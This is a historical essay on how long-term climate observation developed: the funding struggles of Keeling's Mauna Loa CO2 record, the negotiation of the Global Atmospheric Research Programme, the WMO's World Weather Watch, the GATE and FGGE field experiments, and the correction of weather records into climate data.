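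Modern estimates put fossil fuel emissions in 1958–59 at about 2.4 billion tonnes of carbon a year. If all of it had stayed in the air:

2.4 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 1.1 ppm a year

Keeling's first South Pole rate, 1.3 ppm a year, was higher than this. At that rate, the atmosphere would have been gaining 2.7 billion tonnes of carbon a year, more than people were releasing by burning fuel. The 1.4 ppm he used for comparison corresponds to 2.9 billion tonnes, so it was probably too high as well. Forest clearing also adds carbon, so such a gain was possible for a year or two, but it was a poor guide to the years that followed.

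Keeling (1976) and his colleagues reported that the annual average carbon dioxide concentration at Mauna Loa rose by 3.4 per cent between 1959 and 1971, which is about 11 ppm, or 0.9 ppm a year. Emissions from fuel grew over the same period and averaged a little over 3 billion tonnes of carbon a year, enough to add 1.5 ppm a year if all of it had stayed in the air. About three-fifths of it therefore did, and the oceans, perhaps with land plants to a lesser extent, took up the rest. Three-fifths is at the upper end of the 50 to 60 per cent that Sundquist and Keeling give for estimates made in the 1970s and 1980s, and the usual summary of "about half" is a little low for these years.

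Two years of data could not have settled this, because the rate of rise is uneven. It slowed in the mid-1960s and then sped up, at the South Pole as well as on Mauna Loa. Keeling's colleague Robert Bacastow later connected some of the variation with El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. A strong El Niño in 1957–58 may be one reason the first rate was so high. By early 1962, with four years of readings from Mauna Loa, Keeling could tell that a large part of the carbon dioxide was not staying in the air, as Revelle and Suess had predicted.

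The fraction let scientists forecast carbon dioxide from a forecast of fuel use, and President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers did so in 1965. Relying only on the eighteen months of data from the IGY itself would have misled them.

### Who paid after 1958

The measurements nearly ended with the IGY. By November 1958 so little money remained that Keeling would have had to stop. Suess asked Revelle to give Keeling some $10,000 of IGY money that had been set aside for Suess's studies of radioactive carbon. Suess would apply for money for his own laboratory from the Atomic Energy Commission, which was always willing to pay for work on radioactive isotopes. Nobody seems to have objected, and The Discovery of Global Warming explains that agencies in those years trusted leading scientists to spend grants as they saw fit. Keeling then obtained money from the National Science Foundation, whose budget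 was growing after Sputnik.

The IGY had paid for the analysers and given Keeling access to Antarctic bases, ships and military aircraft that he could never have afforded. The Weather Bureau and the National Bureau of Standards, rather than the IGY, financed the Mauna Loa observatory. The IGY made no arrangement for measurements to continue after 1958, and both of Keeling's best sites were soon in danger.

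In 1963 Congress cut the federal budget, and the Weather Bureau had to stop paying for research that did not directly help forecasting. The continuous analyser at the South Pole shut down at the end of that year, although the staff went on filling flasks. Mauna Loa nearly shut too. Its analyser broke down in the spring of 1964, leaving a gap of several months in the record. Keeling blamed the disruption on the threat of closure and used the breakdown to argue for a full-time technician.

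Keeling also believed that the IGY had come just in time. The Swedish chemist Walter Bischof had begun to use an infrared analyser and would probably have had accurate data within a year or two. But the Scandinavians could not afford a remote station, and Keeling thought nobody would have started one once funding had tightened after 1963 without good results to justify it. He was not a neutral judge of his own record's value, but the budget cuts make his argument plausible. If he was right, the IGY brought the discovery forward by several years.

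Official approval did not guarantee funding. The president's advisers recommended in 1965 that the Weather Bureau "and its collaborators" continue the measurements for decades. Within weeks, according to Sundquist and Keeling, a manager at the bureau wrote to invite Bischof to help start its own monitoring programme, without mentioning the collaborators. The manager told Keeling that creative scientists should be free for other work. By 1970 severe cuts threatened Keeling's programme again.

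The environmental movement helped next. Between 1971 and 1975 federal money for monitoring changes in the climate doubled twice. In 1973 a unit of NOAA, which had absorbed the Weather Bureau, took over the running of the Mauna Loa observatory. The unit descended from an office that tracked fallout from atomic tests, and it paid for the carbon dioxide work from a budget for "inadvertent climate modification". This saved the observatory, but Keeling's own programme at Scripps still lacked secure funding. The National Science Foundation did not consider routine measurement part of its job, and the Department of Energy, which later became his main sponsor, at one time required two new discoveries a year. In 1981 the Reagan administration planned to end the department's funding for carbon dioxide monitoring. The dispute was over barely $200,000 a year, and the administration backed down after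 a congressional hearing that Representative Al Gore organised.

International bodies played a small part in the record's survival. Keeling found the WMO's endorsement useful when he argued with American agencies, and the United Nations Environment Programme gave him some money. Hopes that other countries would set up comparable networks were mostly disappointed. The best-known data in climate science survived mainly because of one laboratory and a succession of reluctant American agencies, which weakens the case for treating the data as a product of international organisation. A computer scientist starting a series on this scale in 1958 would have needed a sponsor, but not 67 nations.

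### The record in 2026

Scripps and NOAA now measure carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa separately, with their own instruments, so each record can be checked against the other. NOAA's series goes back to 1974. *Atmospheric carbon dioxide hits record 431 ppm* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reported NOAA's average for April 2026, the highest monthly figure so far. The level was below 320 ppm in 1958, so by the conversion above, the air has gained well over 200 billion tonnes of carbon since then.

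Funding is uncertain again. A proposed NOAA budget for fiscal year 2027 would cut money for several climate monitoring sites, including Mauna Loa, but Congress would have to approve the cuts. In May 2026, Revkin wrote in *Sustaining Long-Term Science in a Short-Term World* that Congress had softened the cuts to science under President Trump's second administration, but that the budget for maintaining Keeling's record was shrinking. In August 2026, NOAA's *Trends in CO2* still listed Mauna Loa and the South Pole among its observatories, and Scripps was still publishing daily values.

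Ralph Keeling has formed a foundation to raise both private and public money for long environmental records. Even the physicist William Happer, who thinks that more carbon dioxide is a good thing, told Revkin in 2017 that he would keep every measuring system going if he could. He said the difficulty was that Congress looks at a fifty-year-old project and asks, "Aren't you finished yet?"

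## How the Global Atmospheric Research Programme was negotiated, 1961–1967

Observing the whole atmosphere at once required the help of many governments, whereas one laboratory could keep the carbon dioxide record going as long as an American agency paid for it. Meteorologists got an unexpected chance to ask for that help in early 1961, when the White House was looking for peaceful space projects to pursue with other countries.

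John F. Kennedy had just become president and hoped to revive talks with the Soviet Union on a nuclear test ban. The United States had launched the first weather satellite, TIROS 1, in April 1960. Bolin (2010), in *Global research initiatives in meteorology and climatology*, recalled that meteorologists recognised most of what they saw in its pictures, but he thought the launch politically important because countries might use such a satellite together. Bruno Rossi, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who advised Kennedy's science adviser Jerome Wiesner, telephoned his colleague Jule Charney and asked for ideas. Charney had led the Princeton group that pioneered computer weather forecasting. He called Thomas Malone, president of the American Meteorological Society, who had left MIT to direct research at an insurance company.

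Malone (1995) recalled in *Reflections on the Human Prospect* that the first meeting with Rossi was aimless until the talk turned to people changing the weather and climate, deliberately or accidentally. Rossi immediately saw a reason for nations to work together. On 21 February Malone brought a group of leading meteorologists, including Harry Wexler of the Weather Bureau, to Boston. They proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union start an international study of global weather processes. The study was meant to put prediction on a scientific basis, so that researchers could then investigate whether large-scale modification of weather and climate was feasible.

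Hindsight may have influenced Malone's phrase "by accident." He was writing in 1995, when the greenhouse effect was a familiar subject, and the words he quotes from the Boston report mention modification but not accidents.

Wiesner liked the plan and wanted Kennedy to put it to Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961. Khrushchev wanted to talk about Berlin, and Kennedy never presented the plan. On 31 August Malone argued for it again in Washington, before a group that included Wiesner, Richard Gardner of the State Department and a CIA official. Wiesner and Gardner quarrelled over it but eventually agreed that it would suit Kennedy's upcoming address to the United Nations.

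Kennedy spoke on 25 September, mostly about disarmament, Berlin and the future of the UN. According to the verbatim record of the UN General Assembly (1961), he offered cooperation "in weather prediction and eventually in weather control" in one sentence, just before a proposal for communications satellites. AIP reports that he also mentioned a better understanding of the world's climate. No such words appear in that passage of the record, but nearly identical ones appear in a report that American meteorologists published the following spring.

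### Why weather control helped

According to Heymann, few meteorologists seriously believed they could control the weather, but in the 1950s and 1960s "weather and climate modification" became a common shorthand in America for meteorological research in general. Experimenters had tried to make rain by treating very cold clouds with dry ice or silver iodide, and a study that Congress ordered in 1953 was cautiously optimistic about the results. Henry Houghton of MIT, who attended the Boston meeting, thought it unthinkable to try modifying the weather on a vast scale before scientists could predict the effects. He also said he shuddered to think what would happen if the Russians found a method first.

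Houghton's two remarks together explain why the subject was so useful. An official who feared Soviet weather control had a reason to pay for research. That research had to start with prediction, because nobody can tell whether an intervention has worked without knowing what the weather would have done anyway. Charney and his colleagues wanted better prediction for its own sake. They needed wide appeal because their speciality was small. Heymann cites Paul Edwards's count of only three groups in the world modelling the general circulation in 1960, and five in 1967.

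Meteorologists had already discussed what they could honestly claim about weather control. In 1958 a National Academy of Sciences committee under Lloyd Berkner, for which Malone led the drafting, had reported that it would be an inexcusable distortion to argue for more research solely on the prospect of weather control, but that the question should not be left out either. The Boston proposal more or less kept to this rule, since it promised only to investigate whether control was feasible. Kennedy's phrase "eventually in weather control" sounded more confident.

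Kennedy had his own reasons, and none of those listed by AIP had much to do with the climate. The American public doubted the value of his expensive plans for space, and a research programme could raise the country's prestige, give it a view of Soviet science, and help establish that satellites were allowed to fly over other nations' territory. The argument about satellites had also made the IGY attractive to the Department of Defense.

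### What the General Assembly asked for

Diplomats turned the speech into the UN General Assembly's *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1961), adopted as resolution 1721 on 20 December. In part C, which deals with the weather, the Assembly recommended that member states and the WMO study how to advance atmospheric science, so as to learn more about the "basic physical forces affecting climate" and about large-scale weather modification, and how to improve forecasting and help countries use it. The WMO was to report on the organisation and money this would require in time for the Assembly's next session. The Assembly mentioned ICSU only as an example of the bodies the WMO might consult.

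Climate entered the official request at this point, in the same clause as weather modification. (Malone's memoir omits weather modification from the resolution, which suggests that his recollections need some checking.) The WMO gave the job to Wexler and his Soviet counterpart Victor Bugaev, whose plan became the World Weather Watch.

This did not satisfy Malone, who wanted university scientists as well as the weather services to have a strong say in the research. At a conference in Canberra days before Kennedy's speech, he had suggested that an ICSU committee lead an international effort. In 1962 Malone was a volunteer aide to Herbert Hollomon, the assistant secretary of commerce whose responsibilities included the Weather Bureau, and asked him for a second resolution that named ICSU. That July Hollomon summoned Malone to Washington to discuss the idea with Gardner. When Malone arrived,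 he found that Hollomon had already persuaded Gardner.

The result was resolution 1802 of 14 December 1962, printed in the UN General Assembly's *Resolutions adopted on the reports of the First Committee* (1962). The Assembly recommended that the WMO develop its plan for stronger weather services and research in more detail, with emphasis on satellites and training, and report on progress after its congress of April 1963. It also invited ICSU, through its unions and national academies, to develop "an expanded programme of atmospheric science research" that would complement the WMO's. Scientists outside the weather services owed this invitation to a volunteer with good connections in one administration. It came with no deadline or money, but it gave them a recognised part in work that governments had requested.

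### Charney's experiment

Charney meanwhile worked out what such a programme should do. In a position paper, probably written in the winter of 1961–62, he argued that computer models were improving so fast that meteorologists would soon be able to predict the motion of the whole atmosphere for long periods, if they had the data. More conventional weather stations and weather ships could never fill the gaps in the network.

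He therefore proposed three stages. Engineers would spend five to ten years developing instruments for satellites, aircraft, balloons and buoys. All the participating nations would then measure the entire atmosphere once or twice a day, but only for several weeks or months. Finally, modellers would use these observations to improve their programs and to test how well they could predict the weather several weeks ahead. Limiting the second stage made the idea practical, because a single very good set of data would be enough for testing models, and observing the whole globe permanently in that much detail would have been far too expensive.

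The American scientific establishment supported him. A 1962 National Academy of Sciences report, to which more than 200 scientists contributed, recommended nearly tripling the country's annual spending on atmospheric research, from $217 million in 1961 to $605 million in 1971. It also included an international programme. A second report, in January 1963, recommended that ICSU develop the basic research and help the WMO draw up the general plan.

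### Five claims to one programme

ICSU now had to decide which of its bodies would do the planning, and almost every level of its hierarchy had a candidate.

| Proposed planning body | Who wanted it |
|---|---|
| A special ICSU committee, like the one for the IGY | The US National Committee, Malone |
| A committee drawn from several unions | Many ICSU officials |
| The International Union of Geodesy and Geophysics (IUGG) | The union's own scientists |
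| The IUGG's association for meteorology | Many of the association's representatives, including its secretary general, Warren Godson |
| The WMO, without ICSU | Graham Sutton, head of the British Meteorological Office |

Heymann's study of this dispute is the fullest, largely because he had a new source, Bert Bolin's correspondence. It lay unsorted in boxes in the basement of Stockholm University's meteorological institute and contains several hundred letters and documents on GARP. Heymann warns that these papers cannot support a reliable and comprehensive history. No other archive is available to check them against, and they make Bolin prominent. For the years before 1963, Heymann had to rely mainly on what Charney and Malone remembered decades later.

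The letters are still useful for correcting Malone's memoir, in which the IUGG's assembly at Berkeley in 1963 finally resolved the impasse. In Heymann's account, Malone lost at the assembly. He had flown to Toronto to win over Godson, who refused, and at Berkeley in August the IUGG's council rejected a special committee in favour of one shared among unions. ICSU set up this inter-union committee in November and made Bolin its chairman. Four unions and five associations of the IUGG were to nominate members. Bolin tried to get Charney appointed but failed.

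Bolin thought the committee far too large and too dependent on formalities to start anything ambitious. He complained to a friend that the difficulties of working through its hierarchy were "just unbelievable". The leaders of the meteorology association, who wanted the programme for themselves, also told their colleagues that making the committee permanent would largely waste valuable scientists' time.

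The inter-union committee met in Florence on 14 and 15 May 1964 to consider proposals for the programme, during a conference of ICSU's Committee on Space Research (COSPAR). Only the United States had sent a detailed plan. West Germany, Thailand, Israel and New Zealand had sent less detailed ones. Bolin persuaded those present to support the American plan and refer the others to the meteorology association. He then persuaded them to abolish their own committee and ask COSPAR to replace it with a working group that he would chair. COSPAR agreed on 20 May.

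The IUGG's president, Joseph Kaplan, had sent Malone to Florence in his place and was very unhappy with what he heard. But he trusted Bolin, and in June ICSU's executive committee reached a compromise. It accepted the American plan in principle, dropped the inter-union committee and approved the COSPAR group, but put the programme's development under the IUGG. Bolin had failed to move the programme to COSPAR, but he had got rid of the committee, and Kaplan let him help choose the next one.

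### Sutcliffe's objection

The new IUGG Committee on Atmospheric Sciences was nearly complete by December 1964, with Bolin as chairman and Malone as secretary. Its members included two Soviet scientists, Alexander Oboukhov and Kirill Kondratiev. Bolin had gone to Moscow with Kaplan and Malone that spring to discuss the plans, and had found Oboukhov sympathetic.

The strongest critic was Reginald Sutcliffe, a British meteorologist and vice-president of the meteorology association. In March he had complained that the Florence meeting was badly prepared and should wait until autumn, when the WMO and national representatives could discuss the proposals properly. In September he objected to handing the programme to "a few dynamicists", specialists in the motion of the air, who would be chosen as individuals and could add members themselves. He wrote that this would let certain enthusiasts press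 on with their own projects, when it was more important to encourage atmospheric science broadly.

Bolin answered that a large programme had to begin with a few people working on specific problems. One person could work on the dynamics of the experiment, another on radiation and a third on instruments. If they produced something good, he argued, official recognition would follow. He listened to Sutcliffe and offered compromises, but did not give up the small committee.

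Sutcliffe had a point, because ICSU's deadline for proposals fell only about four months after it created the inter-union committee, and the Americans, who had been preparing since 1961, were bound to be far ahead. The programme did become largely what Charney wanted. Heymann suspects some rivalry, because Sutcliffe had called in 1961 for the WMO to have its own research programme, but that does not make his objection wrong. In Bolin's favour, the representative committee had accomplished very little. Bolin's smaller committee met only three times in a little over two years and left the work to groups of specialists. In 1966 an American panel under Charney published a detailed study of how satellites, balloons and buoys could observe the globe.

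Bolin also took care to involve the WMO. The committee met in its building in Geneva, where Charney gave a lecture on why the programme was needed. He argued that calculations with the new models might become "mere academic exercises" without observations to start from and check against. The WMO's secretary general, David Davies, came out of his office to listen, and Malone credits the lecture with much of the WMO's later cooperation. Heymann dates the meeting to 8–11 February 1964, under the old committee, but 1965 seems more likely. Malone's description fits the new committee, which first met in February 1965, and 8 February 1964 was a Saturday.

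### Stockholm, Lucerne and Rome

Davies's support soon led to a $75,000 grant from the Ford Foundation, which had asked his advice. The grant paid for staff and a long planning conference. The WMO and ICSU jointly supported an executive secretary, Rolando Garcia of Argentina.

The conference took place near Stockholm from 28 June to 11 July 1967. Malone counted more than 50 scientists, while Heymann's figure is about 70. The participants produced a 144-page report on the programme, by then called GARP. The report had to pass through the meteorology association, the IUGG and ICSU's executive committee, in that order, before the WMO's executive could consider it. In September Garcia drove a hundred copies to Lucerne in a small Fiat, arriving just as the association's meeting began.

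Bolin presented the plan, and John Mason, who by then headed the British Meteorological Office, attacked it. Malone remembers him as "quite critical", and a biography of Sutcliffe, quoted by Heymann, describes Mason's opposition as strident. Neither account gives his reasons. Mason's predecessor, Sutton, had wanted the WMO to run any such programme alone, and Mason may have agreed, but this is a guess. Heymann thinks the British positions on GARP need more research.

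Sutcliffe replied quietly that the plan seemed to have considerable merit, whatever its shortcomings, and that the association should approve it. This hardly dealt with Mason's criticisms, whatever they were, but it came from a respected compatriot who had opposed Bolin's methods three years earlier. By 1967 several dozen scientists had reviewed the plan and the WMO was a full partner, which may have met some of Sutcliffe's concerns. Malone, who was chairing, called for a vote, and the association approved the plan almost unanimously. The remaining approvals were routine. Mason later became a strong supporter of GARP and for several years chaired the scientific committee of the World Climate Research Programme.

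Malone travelled between Davies in Geneva and ICSU's secretary general in Zurich to settle the terms of a formal agreement. The two organisations concluded it in Rome in October 1967, and a meeting of governments and scientists in Brussels officially launched the programme in 1968.

### The Joint Organizing Committee

The agreement left policy to the scientists of the Joint Organizing Committee and funding to the government boards. A small full-time staff in Geneva helped with planning, and panels of specialists designed the individual projects. Each nation also had a panel to guide its share of the work. The National Academy of Sciences appointed the one in the United States.

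A proposal for an experiment at sea would therefore start with scientists, who could judge whether it was worth doing, and then go to people who could commit ships, aircraft and money. Governments could decline to pay, but they did not choose the scientific questions. The IGY's committee had been similarly free to choose its questions, but it belonged to ICSU alone and had no permanent partner among governments.

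Robert White, who took over the US Weather Bureau in 1963, praised the committee in 1982 as an institutional innovation that could operate "with great independence and freedom". He had been closely involved in the programme, so his approval is to be expected. AIP also regards the complicated structure as an advantage, at least for people who knew how to work it, such as Bolin, who chaired the committee from 1968 to 1971. Coming from neutral Sweden helped him, but his colleagues valued him more for listening to people who disagreed with him.

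The scientists kept cooperating through some awkward moments. The 1974 experiment in the tropical Atlantic took place during an oil shortage, and Malone recalled that the Soviet participants offered fuel to keep the American research ships at sea.

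## How weather observation became a permanent global system

GARP's planners meant to observe the whole atmosphere intensively for only a few weeks or months, but a climate record takes decades. Only the national weather services employed enough observers to maintain one. They had been trying to combine their readings since 1873, when they founded the International Meteorological Organization (IMO).

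### The weakness of the IMO

Weather crosses a small European country in hours, so its forecasters needed their neighbours' readings, and the telegraph could deliver them. But the weather services used different units and observed at different times of day. The IMO agreed on common standards but, as Edwards points out, could only recommend them. It had no permanent secretariat until 1926, and the secretariat never had more than $20,000 a year to spend. The Dutch meteorologist Christophorus Buys Ballot proposed an international fund for stations on islands and in other remote places, but his proposal failed.

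The Réseau Mondial was the IMO's attempt to collect weather data from around the world. The French meteorologist Léon Teisserenc de Bort had proposed in 1905 to gather the data by telegraph. The IMO settled for monthly and annual averages of pressure, temperature and rainfall from two stations in each ten-degree square, an area about twice the size of France. Most of the figures came by post. Staff had to chase distant observers and reconcile readings taken by different methods, and no government had promised to help. The data for 1911 were published in 1917, and the series ended with the data for 1932.

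Governments accepted obligations when they saw an urgent need. In 1919 they signed a convention on air navigation that required them to exchange weather reports by radio several times a day, under a commission of their own. The IMO set up a rival commission for aviation the same year, but the governments ignored it. Many directors of weather services had preferred to meet as scientists because they feared politicians would interfere. Now they risked losing control of their standards. By 1939 the IMO's president, Theodor Hesselberg, wanted its resolutions to bind countries more tightly. The war delayed the change. In 1945 a standard handbook of meteorology omitted a survey of the codes that countries used for weather reports because they were "far too numerous".

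### What changed when states became members

Thirty-one governments signed the convention that created the WMO, but they gave it little power over themselves. Members had to "do their utmost" to carry out its decisions, yet they could refuse any of them by writing to the secretary-general with their reasons. The Soviet weather service, for example, kept observing every two hours when most others thought every three was enough, so the two schedules coincided only every six hours.

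In 1955 the WMO's congress divided its rules into "standard" rules, which it expected all members to follow, and "recommended" rules, which were optional. The standard rules covered what was needed for a minimal set of global data. Edwards reports that departures even from these remained common for many years. But a director who departed from one now had to explain himself to colleagues he would meet again at the next congress, and Edwards counts this peer pressure among the WMO's main powers.

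Making the organisation intergovernmental also had a drawback. The IMO had dealt with weather services regardless of who governed their countries. The WMO followed the United Nations in admitting only recognised sovereign states as full members, which shut out the People's Republic of China. China shared no weather data before 1956.

The WMO had more success with training and equipment. In 1951 Libya was about to become independent with a weather service staffed mainly by foreigners, and the WMO's first congress asked for a plan to keep the service running. The following year the WMO spent $23,000 on help for four countries. Some forty new nations then emerged from the colonial empires. By 1972 the WMO and the UN's development programmes had together spent about $55 million on meteorological aid, which paid for some 700 expert visits and 1,500 fellowships in about 100 countries. The United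 States gave most of the WMO's share, and the Soviet Union typically gave about half as much, nearly all of it in kind.

Over twenty years, $55 million comes to less than $30,000 a year for each of 100 countries. That was too little to run a weather service, but it could train the staff, who learned the WMO's methods. Richer members also donated instruments that met the WMO's standards, so weather services adopted those standards when they began using the equipment. The donors benefited too, because their own forecasts needed readings from Africa and the tropics. The historian Joshua Howe, interviewed for Eos' *Science Without Borders* (2023), says that the United Nations was struggling to keep its legitimacy as the colonies became independent, and that programmes like this one gave the new nations "a seat at the table".

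### The World Weather Watch

Harry Wexler and Victor Bugaev finished their plan for the World Weather Watch in June 1962. According to Rasmussen's *International Cooperation in Meteorology*, their main idea was that no weather service should have to do every step of forecasting itself. Each would contribute observations, a few large centres would process them, and all would receive the results. The WMO's congress approved the concept in April 1963 and, after four years of planning, adopted a first detailed plan in 1967, covering 1968 to 1971.

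The plan had three main technical parts. The observing system consisted of surface stations, balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites. The telecommunication system connected national networks to regional hubs, and the hubs to a fast main circuit around the world. The processing system had three world centres, in Washington, Moscow and Melbourne, with regional and national centres below them. The weather services owned and paid for nearly all of it, while the WMO set the rules for connecting the parts.

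In the mid-1970s, a weather service in West Africa might release a balloon at noon Greenwich time. The crew would write its readings of pressure, temperature, humidity and wind as groups of figures in a WMO code, which a meteorologist anywhere could read without knowing the crew's language. The national network would carry the message to a regional hub, which would store it and forward it to the main circuit.

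At a world centre, a computer combined the reading with the other noon readings to estimate the state of the atmosphere at every point on a regular grid, then used this estimate to calculate the weather for the coming days. The centre sent its results back along the same circuits, and regional centres added detail. In return for a few lines of figures, the service that had released the balloon could base its local forecast on results that drew on every other service's readings. The IGY's weather data, by contrast, did not appear in full until 1961.

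This exchange gave governments a reason to keep paying for observations they might otherwise have cut. The WMO says that every country, even the largest, gets much more from the exchange than it puts in. The WMO is promoting its own work, but the claim is plausible because forecasting more than a few days ahead requires data from the whole globe, which no country can collect from its own territory.

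The system never quite matched the plan. Rasmussen, who greatly admires it, reports that the regional circuits often failed and that trained staff kept leaving the weather services of developing countries. Weather services lost an expensive radiosonde and balloon with every flight, so the upper-air network remained thinner than the planners had wanted. Research could help by showing which observations mattered most and whether satellites could replace any of them.

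### The Atlantic Tropical Experiment, 1974

GARP's first large field experiment addressed a weakness in the computer models. Models in the 1960s calculated the weather at points much too far apart to represent a single thunderstorm. Yet storms over warm tropical seas lift huge amounts of heat and moisture, which help to drive winds across the planet. Modellers therefore had to estimate the combined effect of all the storms between grid points, a procedure called parameterisation. To do this well, they had to know how the storms and the larger pattern of winds affected each other.

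The planners wanted to study this in the western Pacific, around the Marshall Islands. In March 1970 a conference in Brussels moved the experiment to the Atlantic. The only reason given in its report was that there would probably not be enough international support for the Pacific site. Zhang, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *Relocation of GATE from the Pacific to the Atlantic*, found a better explanation in Jule Charney's papers. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had written to the National Research Council that ships and aircraft could not use the Marshall Islands for support. Without bases nearby, the costs might have been prohibitive. The American military wanted global forecasts for its own use, as Conway (2010) points out in *The World According to GARP*, but evidently not enough to share its Pacific bases. Japan withdrew after the move and ran an experiment in the East China Sea instead.

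The GARP Atlantic Tropical Experiment (GATE) ran from 15 June to 23 September 1974. It used 39 ships, 13 research aircraft based in Dakar, Senegal, six satellites and more than 1,000 land stations. More than 5,000 people from 72 countries took part. A lower figure of 20 countries probably covers only those that sent ships or aircraft. Joachim Kuettner, an American, chaired the team that chose each day's flights, and the Soviet scientist Yuri Tarbaev was his deputy.

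The organisers arranged the ships to observe the same weather on several scales at once. Ships spread across the Atlantic recorded disturbances thousands of kilometres long. Off West Africa, other ships formed two hexagons, one inside the other, to follow clusters of storm clouds and the parts of each cluster. Radars on four ships and instruments on the aircraft measured individual clouds.

According to *Celebrating 50 Years since GATE* (Jenney, Houze and colleagues, 2025), the main surprise came from the radars, which showed that much of the rain fell from large organised systems and that about 40 per cent of it came from broad, layered cloud. The planners had expected mostly separate towers of cloud, as had the theories behind the models. The finding changed estimates of where the air gained heat. Water vapour releases heat when it condenses, but melting snow and evaporating rain cool the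 air under the layered cloud, so the storms' heating is concentrated higher up than modellers had thought. Aircraft measurements also showed that air rises and sinks two and a half to three times more slowly in storms over tropical oceans than in those over land.

Many of the measurements were poor. Sea salt on the aircraft's thermometers attracted moisture and made some readings too high, the ships warmed the air around them, and only about half the weather sensors on the moored buoys worked. But the scientists learned to recognise these errors, and they published 338 refereed papers in the next fifteen years, not counting two volumes in Russian. The 40 per cent figure matters for climate research because a model that calculates the effect of more carbon dioxide has to represent tropical storms.

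### The First GARP Global Experiment, 1978–79

Charney's proposal to observe the entire atmosphere took much longer to carry out. Planners drew up the first outline near Stockholm in 1967, according to the WMO. They had in mind a first experiment and a complete one, which probably explains why the one they carried out is called the First GARP Global Experiment. Also known as the Global Weather Experiment, it ran from December 1978 to November 1979, with two periods of extra observations in the tropics. Its organisers wanted to find out how far ahead better data would let the models forecast. One aim of the American plan, as quoted on *FGGE*, a page by SSEC, a space research centre at the University of Wisconsin, was to design the best combination of instruments for routine forecasting afterwards.

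Rasmussen credits the full international set of satellites to the experiment of 1979. It had four satellites in orbits that passed near the poles and five in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator and can track the winds by following the clouds. Some accounts imply an earlier date, but the set cannot have been complete in 1973, because the European Space Agency, which provided one of the satellites, was founded only in 1975. Nitta (1977), *FGGE観測体系と研究計画の現状*, a progress report by a forecaster at the Japan Meteorological Agency, describes the system of about 1973 as a magnificent proposal. Part of it did exist by then. WMO's *From Observations to Service Delivery* names the American satellite NOAA-2, launched in 1972, as the first of an operational series that could measure temperature at different heights. The United States began routine global forecasts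 in September 1974 with the help of such data.

Satellites measured how temperature changed with height, but forecasters also needed the pressure at the surface, which nobody had for most of the southern oceans. Ships and aircraft therefore dropped drifting buoys, which reported through satellites. WMO (1979) counted 368 of them, some laid by 41 ships from about 15 countries. There were 301 buoys between 20 and 65 degrees south, or about one for each area of ocean the size of Sweden. Balloons drifted around the tropics at great height, airliners sent in readings, and other aircraft dropped instruments by parachute.

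The benefit is easiest to see in retrospective forecasts. *WMO Data Exchange* (Riishojgaard, Zillman and colleagues, 2021) reports a test in which a modern model "forecast" the weather of every day since 1950, using only the observations available at the time. The model was the same throughout, so any improvement had to come from the observations. Forecasts for Australia and New Zealand improved very sharply around 1979. Those for Europe improved less, because balloon stations and weather ships had surrounded Europe since the 1950s.

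Two of the authors, John Zillman, who was president of the WMO, and Adrian Simmons, who worked for the European forecasting centre, had reason to think well of the programme. The test is still strong evidence, because it separates the effect of the data from that of better computers. The improvement also lasted, since weather services kept the new satellites and buoys going after the experiment. In this respect GARP did better than the IGY.

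### How weather data become climate data

Forecasters can tolerate errors that would ruin a climate record. A thermometer that reads half a degree too warm hardly affects tomorrow's forecast, but if a weather service installed it in 1980, the record will show half a degree of warming that never happened. That error is large compared with the Earth's total warming since 1900, which *A Vast Machine* (Edwards, 2010) puts at about 0.75°C.

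Moving a station can have the same effect. Suppose a town moved its weather station in 1970 to an airfield 100 metres higher, where the air is typically about 0.6°C cooler. The neighbouring stations stayed where they were. The figures here are invented, and the temperatures are averages in °C.

| | 1960s | 1970s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station that moved, as recorded | 10.0 | 9.6 | −0.4 |
| Neighbouring stations | 11.0 | 11.2 | +0.2 |
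| Difference between them | −1.0 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| Station that moved, corrected | 10.0 | 10.2 | +0.2 |

The uncorrected record shows the town cooling by 0.4°C when it had warmed by 0.2°C. Comparing the station with its neighbours reveals the error. Weather that affects one station usually affects the others, so the difference between their readings should stay nearly constant, but it jumps by 0.6°C in the year of the move. Adding 0.6°C to each of the station's readings after the move removes the jump.

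This works only if the neighbours are reliable. If the weather service had given every station a new type of thermometer in 1970, all the readings would have shifted together and the comparison would not have revealed the change. To detect such a change, researchers need to know the history of the instruments. According to Edwards, they began checking old records in this way in the 1970s, sometimes reading by reading, and found misapplied standards and even faked logbooks. Errors at single stations tend to cancel out in a global average, since some station moves raise the recorded temperature and others lower it, but errors caused by a change across a whole network do not.

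Edwards sums this up as "without models, there are no data," in reply to people who reject climate models and ask for pure observations instead. He counts any calculation that turns readings into a usable record as a model, so the table above is a model in his sense. He is right that nobody can average the world's thermometer readings without such adjustments. This does not show that a simulation of the next century is as reliable as a corrected thermometer record, and Edwards does not claim that it is.

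Corrected station records still leave gaps over the oceans and high in the air. Since the 1990s, researchers have filled many of them with a method called reanalysis. Forecasting centres store daily estimates of the state of the atmosphere, but they also keep improving their models, and a change of model can look like a change of climate. In a reanalysis, researchers therefore run a single version of the model through decades of old observations. The model forecasts the weather a few hours ahead, a program adjusts the forecast towards the actual readings, and the next forecast starts from the adjusted state. The result covers every point on the model's grid, including places where nobody was observing.

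The archive of the World Weather Watch made reanalysis possible. Researchers can also return to the field experiments with better tools than the participants had. Fink, Vincent and colleagues re-examined the summer of GATE with a European reanalysis in *Mean State and Wave Disturbances During Phases I, II, and III*. Reanalysis uses a fixed model, but the observations still change over time. Satellites and buoys improved the data on the southern hemisphere in the 1970s, and that change can create a false trend. Reanalysis is therefore better evidence about recent decades than about the 1950s.

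Weather services had not designed their network for climate research, although the planners of the World Weather Watch and GARP had expected to serve it as well as forecasting. *The GCOS at 20 years* (2012) recounts that in 1990 the second World Climate Conference declared the existing systems for observing the climate inadequate and deteriorating. Governments responded by setting up a Global Climate Observing System in 1992. Riishojgaard and colleagues noted in 2021 that ground-based coverage had shrunk over the previous twenty years in many parts of the world, especially in developing countries.

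### Could governments disown the findings?

Edwards thinks that the weather network changed politics as well as science. He uses the term "infrastructural globalism" for the way people come to study and govern the world as a single unit because they depend on permanent worldwide systems. Almost every state supplied data to the World Weather Watch and relied on what it got back, since a separate network would have been far too expensive for most of them. As measurements accumulated, scientists reconciled many of the contradictions between them, and from 1988 the IPCC drew governments into assessing the results. By then, Edwards argues, states had taken part in producing the evidence at every stage and found it harder and harder to ignore.

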